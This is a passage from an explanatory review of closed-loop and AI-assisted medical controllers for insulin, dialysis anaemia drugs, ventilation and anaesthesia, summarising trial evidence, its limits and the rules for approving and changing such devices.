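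The same review reports that the systems had similar risks of severe low glucose and of ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. The trials therefore give strong evidence of better glucose control but not of fewer emergencies, which are too rare for most of these studies to measure well.

### Neural networks that copy a controller

The University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes what its researchers call the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas. Fifteen adults used each of two systems for 20 hours in a hotel: an advanced experimental controller and a neural network trained to approximate its decisions. Time in range was 87% with the original and 86% with the network, which needed about a sixth of the computation. The network could therefore run on a small pump, but it was not trained to predict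 patients better.

A later version, AIDANET, shrank the network from about 3,500 kilobytes to 11. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, 99% of its small doses were within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's. For the woman in the example, an error of that size changes glucose by only 1.3 mg/dL. If the network gave that much extra insulin every five minutes for three hours, the errors would total 46 mg/dL, although the sensor would probably reveal the drift sooner. Agreement on single doses is reassuring but does not replace a test over whole days.

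*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports a test in which six adults with type 1 diabetes spent seven days on AIDANET and seven on their usual care. Time in range on AIDANET averaged 67.7% (standard deviation 9.4 points) without meal announcements. With only six people, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 58% to 78%. A larger trial, which TrialX lists as recruiting, is designed to compare AIDANET with and without meal announcements over two four-week phases.

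Other software advises doctors instead of controlling a pump. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients* (2025) was a randomised trial in hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025) reports that, among 149 adults, the software's dosing was noninferior to that of senior endocrinologists. This means only that the software was not worse by more than a set margin, not that it was better, as the epocrates title might suggest. The result is still much better evidence than a retrospective score, because the trial assigned patients to the software at random.

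### Anaemia in dialysis

People on dialysis often have too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Doctors treat them with iron and erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), drugs that prompt the bone marrow to make red blood cells. The response takes weeks, so doctors are slow to see how well a dose worked. KDIGO (2026), the international kidney guideline group, advises monthly checks of haemoglobin and iron during iron treatment.

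The Anemia Control Model, made by the dialysis company Fresenius Medical Care, is a learned dynamics model that uses a neural network to predict how haemoglobin will respond to different drug doses. Barbieri, Bolzoni and colleagues developed the network to forecast haemoglobin three months ahead (*Performance of a Predictive Model for Long-Term Hemoglobin Response to Darbepoetin*, 2016). The software scores each simulated dose, favouring those that reach the haemoglobin target with little drug, and suggests the best one to a doctor. It makes no suggestion if the dose records contain errors or the patient has missed too many treatments, which is a simple form of deferral.

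*An international observational study suggests that artificial intelligence for clinical decision support* (Barbieri, Molina and colleagues, 2016) compared 12 months of standard care with the following 12 months of software-guided care. The study covered 752 patients at three clinics.

| Measure | Before | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin values on target | 70.6% | 76.6% |
| Median dose of darbepoetin, an ESA (µg/kg/month) | 0.63 | 0.46 |
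| Variation within a patient (standard deviation, g/dL) | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Better control with 27% less drug is promising, but there was no comparison group in the same period, so other changes between the two years could explain part of the difference. For example, Fresenius clinics have had a quality programme with monthly haemoglobin targets since 2014, and such a programme could improve the figures without any software.

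When doctors followed the software's suggestions, 83.2% of haemoglobin values were on target. This figure may overstate the software's effect, because doctors may accept advice more readily for stable patients. If they followed half of the suggestions, 70% of values would have been on target in the other half, about the same as before doctors had the software. This could mean that the software helped only when doctors followed it, or that they followed it mainly for patients who were easy to treat.

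### Later evidence on anaemia software

A larger study, *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk* (Garbelli, Baro Salvador and colleagues, 2024), matched about 1,950 patients treated with the software to the same number from clinics that did not use it. Patients treated with the software had fewer hospital admissions (74.3 versus 86.7 per 100 patient-years), but survival did not clearly differ (hazard ratio 0.93, p = 0.51).

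The paper describes the remaining differences between the matched groups as negligible or very small, but its own data show large ones. In the software group, 74.6% received haemodiafiltration, a more intensive form of dialysis, compared with 19.5% of the comparison group. More of the software group also had an arteriovenous fistula, a connection to the bloodstream that tends to cause fewer acute complications (78% against 66%). The researchers could not adjust for haemodiafiltration because it was largely the clinics with the software that offered it. They also included only patients whose doctors had accepted more than 65% of the software's suggestions, which creates the same problem as judging VentPilot by agreement with its advice.

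A trial of the software outside Fresenius clinics, at King's College Hospital in London, ended early. It was another before-and-after comparison, which enrolled 88 patients and stopped in May 2019, about five months after it began. The registry entry, copied in trials.co's *Artificial Intelligence for Optimal Anemia Management in End-stage Renal Disease*, attributes the stop to "unforeseen issues" caused by standard practice at the hospital, without further explanation. This is little evidence about the model's accuracy, but it suggests that software developed around one company's routines may not fit another hospital.

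The best trial evidence in anaemia is for a controller based on a physiological model. Fuertinger, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Individualized Anemia Therapy on Hemoglobin Stability*, randomly assigned 96 American dialysis patients to a standard dosing protocol or to software that combines equations for red blood cell production with a predictive controller. The software estimates each patient's red cell lifespan and other traits from routine data and recommends an ESA dose every two weeks.

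Over 26 weeks, the median share of haemoglobin values on target was 47% with the software and 38% with the protocol, an estimated difference of 10 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 16). The software group used about 25% less drug, and haemoglobin fluctuated in 45% of its patients, compared with 82% under the protocol. Clinicians overrode 31 of 561 recommendations.

The patients and staff knew who was in which group. More of the protocol group had diabetes (68% against 45%), although adjusting for this barely changed the result. The trial required at least two measurements a week beforehand, which these clinics could provide because they monitor the blood during dialysis. A clinic that tests once a month might see less benefit. The trial did not compare the physiological model with the neural one.

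All these studies assume that the haemoglobin target is right. Fuertinger and colleagues note that high haemoglobin is associated with different outcomes in observational studies than in randomised trials where doctors deliberately aim for it. In those trials, high targets led to more strokes, blood clots and other serious complications, so even a controller that hit such a target perfectly would have harmed patients.

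### A ventilator controller tested on a mechanical lung

In pressure-controlled ventilation, a clinician sets the pressure that the airway should have at each moment of a breath, and the machine opens and closes valves to follow it. Most controllers for open-source ventilators use the *PID* rule, which needs no model of the lung:

u = αε + βΣε + γΔε

Here ε is the gap between actual and intended pressure, Σε is the sum of recent gaps, and Δε is the latest change in that gap. A PID controller can overshoot the target or oscillate around it, and settings that work well for one lung may work poorly for another.

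Suo, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Mechanical Ventilation Control*, trained a replacement in three steps:

1. They connected a ventilator to a mechanical lung with adjustable stiffness and airway resistance, ran a safe standard controller, and added random bursts of air flow during each breath.
2. They trained neural networks to predict the next pressure from recent pressures and valve settings, with separate networks for the first moments of a breath.
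3. They used this simulator to train a neural network that adds a correction to the PID rule, and penalised large corrections so that the controller would not exploit errors in the simulator.

Because the bursts of extra flow were random, no hidden factor could influence both the bursts and the pressure that followed, which is a common problem in hospital records. The researchers also kept the bursts close to the standard controller's settings, so the simulator had data where the new controller would need it.

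On the mechanical lung, the learned controller followed the intended pressure more closely than the best PID controller at each lung setting, even though the PID values came from an exhaustive search on the same lung. The advantage was proportionally larger when a single controller had to handle six settings. Training took fewer than 100 simulated breaths, while two standard model-free methods took tens of thousands.

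The mechanical lung represents a fully sedated patient, who never coughs or tries to breathe. The study also left out commercial ventilators, whose software the researchers could not modify. The controller only follows a pressure that a clinician has chosen. Choosing that pressure is a treatment decision with effects over hours and days, and no trial has yet tested VentPilot for that task.

The group's data was used in a 2021 public competition on predicting airway pressure, which tested forecasting, not control. Commercial ventilators that adjust their own settings, such as those with the INTELLiVENT-ASV mode, use physiological rules to respond to oxygen and carbon dioxide readings.

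### Closed-loop anaesthesia

Anaesthesia suits automatic control because the drug propofol acts within minutes and an anaesthetist stays in the room. Many infusion pumps already use a pharmacokinetic model, which predicts how a drug spreads through the body. One of its equations describes the delay between the blood and the brain:

dCₑ/dt = k(Cₚ − Cₑ)

Cₚ is the drug's concentration in the blood, Cₑ is its concentration where it acts, and k sets how quickly Cₑ approaches Cₚ. The equations come from pharmacology, but researchers estimated their parameters from people's blood samples, so the model is mixed.

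A closed-loop system adds feedback from the patient, usually the bispectral index, a score from 0 to 100 calculated from brain waves. Anaesthetists generally aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. In a randomised trial of 164 patients that Ngai Liu and colleagues published in 2006, the index was in that range 89% of the time with automatic control and 70% with manual control. The controller was built to regulate the same index used to judge it, so this large difference does not show that patients recovered better.

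Hospitals may not adopt a device even if it controls treatment well. In 2013, the FDA approved SEDASYS, which gave propofol during endoscopy and could reduce or stop the drug if the patient's breathing slowed or oxygen level fell. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 because of poor sales.

### What these controllers have in common

| Controller | Model | Feedback | What it adjusts | Human role |
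|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Usually physiological | About every 5 minutes | Insulin | Announces meals |
| Anemia Control Model | Learned | Monthly | ESA and iron | Accepts or rejects each dose |
| Fuertinger and colleagues' software | Physiological, fitted to each patient | At least weekly | ESA | Reviews each dose |
| Suo and colleagues' ventilator | Learned, added to a PID rule | Many times per breath | Air flow | Sets the intended pressure |
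| Closed-loop propofol | Mixed | Every few seconds | Propofol | Supervises throughout |

Each system controls one or two treatments and has a clear target. Most also get frequent feedback, but the anaemia software works without readings every few minutes. A controller needs enough measurements to correct a wrong dose before it does serious harm. Red blood cells live for up to about four months, so even weekly tests give a controller several chances to adjust the dose.

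Data from deliberately varied doses are less common. The ventilator controller had such data, and the insulin and propofol models draw on experiments with volunteers. The Anemia Control Model learned from ordinary clinic records, so its forecasts could be confounded. Frequent testing reduces the harm from confounding only if the model gets the direction of the drug's effect right.

Controllers also need a safe fallback. An insulin pump can return to preset rates, a ventilator to a standard controller, and an anaesthetist can take over. The septic patient's treatment as a whole has no such fallback, because doctors do not know which combination of fluid and vasopressor is safe for him. A controller could reasonably adjust norepinephrine to keep his mean blood pressure at 65 mmHg, since the pressure responds within minutes and monitors show it continuously. It is much harder to determine whether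 65 is the right target for him or whether he needs fluid instead, because the effects on his organs and survival appear later.

### Meals, exercise and faulty sensors

Meals remain difficult for insulin controllers, even though glucose readings are frequent, insulin acts within hours, and the pump has only one drug to control. A meal can raise glucose faster than insulin injected under the skin can lower it. As *Technology in the management of diabetes in hospitalised adults* explains, approved outpatient systems therefore rely on users to announce meals. CamAPS HX, a fully automatic system that researchers have tested in hospital, is an exception.

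In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this with a neural network that detects meals from glucose readings. It detected 83.3% of meals, on average 25.9 minutes after they began, but 16.6% of its detections were false. For every 100 meals, it would therefore give insulin about 17 times when nobody had eaten. In a randomised crossover trial, the system did not significantly reduce the total rise in glucose over the four hours after unannounced meals.

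Giving a larger dose after each detection would help with real meals but make false detections more dangerous. Researchers are still studying the problem. In July 2026, *The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto et al., 2026) reported a pilot trial of unannounced breakfasts in adolescents using closed-loop systems.

Exercise causes the opposite problem. It can make the body more sensitive to insulin, and by the time glucose starts to fall, the pump may already have delivered too much. The pump can stop, but it cannot remove insulin from the body. Some experimental systems also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

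A missing sensor signal is relatively easy to handle because the pump can detect it and return to preset rates. A wrong signal is more dangerous. If a sensor reads 210 when true glucose is 110, the controller in the earlier example would give 2.5 units to reach 110, and the patient's true glucose would fall towards 10. The fallback would not trigger, and the limit on active insulin would not prevent the first dose. Capping the size of automatic corrections and checking for sudden jumps in the readings would reduce the harm, but a slowly drifting sensor could still get past both safeguards.

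### Approval and later changes

The FDA regulates interoperable insulin controllers, which can work with different makers' pumps and sensors, under 21 CFR 862.1356. Manufacturers must provide clinical data from the people and situations the device is for, and test whether users can operate it safely. They must also show that treatment stays safe if the connection to a pump or sensor fails and later returns. In its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices in general, the agency asks developers to plan for sensor faults and define a fallback.

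The European Union's Medical Device Regulation places closed-loop systems in class III, its highest risk class, when their built-in diagnostic function largely determines treatment. Software that only informs a doctor's treatment decision is usually in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. The London trial's registry entry lists the Anemia Control Model as a class I device under the older European directive, and Garbelli and colleagues report that it is now certified under the new regulation.

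A manufacturer that changes a model after approval normally needs another review if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In the United States, it can instead ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* in advance. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan must describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, but it needs another review for anything outside the plan. In Europe, the notified body that certified a class III device must approve changes that could affect its safety or performance.

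These rules matter for learned controllers because of policy shift. If a pump gives more insulin whenever glucose is rising, a network retrained on its records could learn that insulin raises glucose, and the network might still pass a change plan that checks only forecast accuracy. The manufacturer should also test the direction and size of insulin's effect, using the simulator or small, deliberately varied doses within safe limits.
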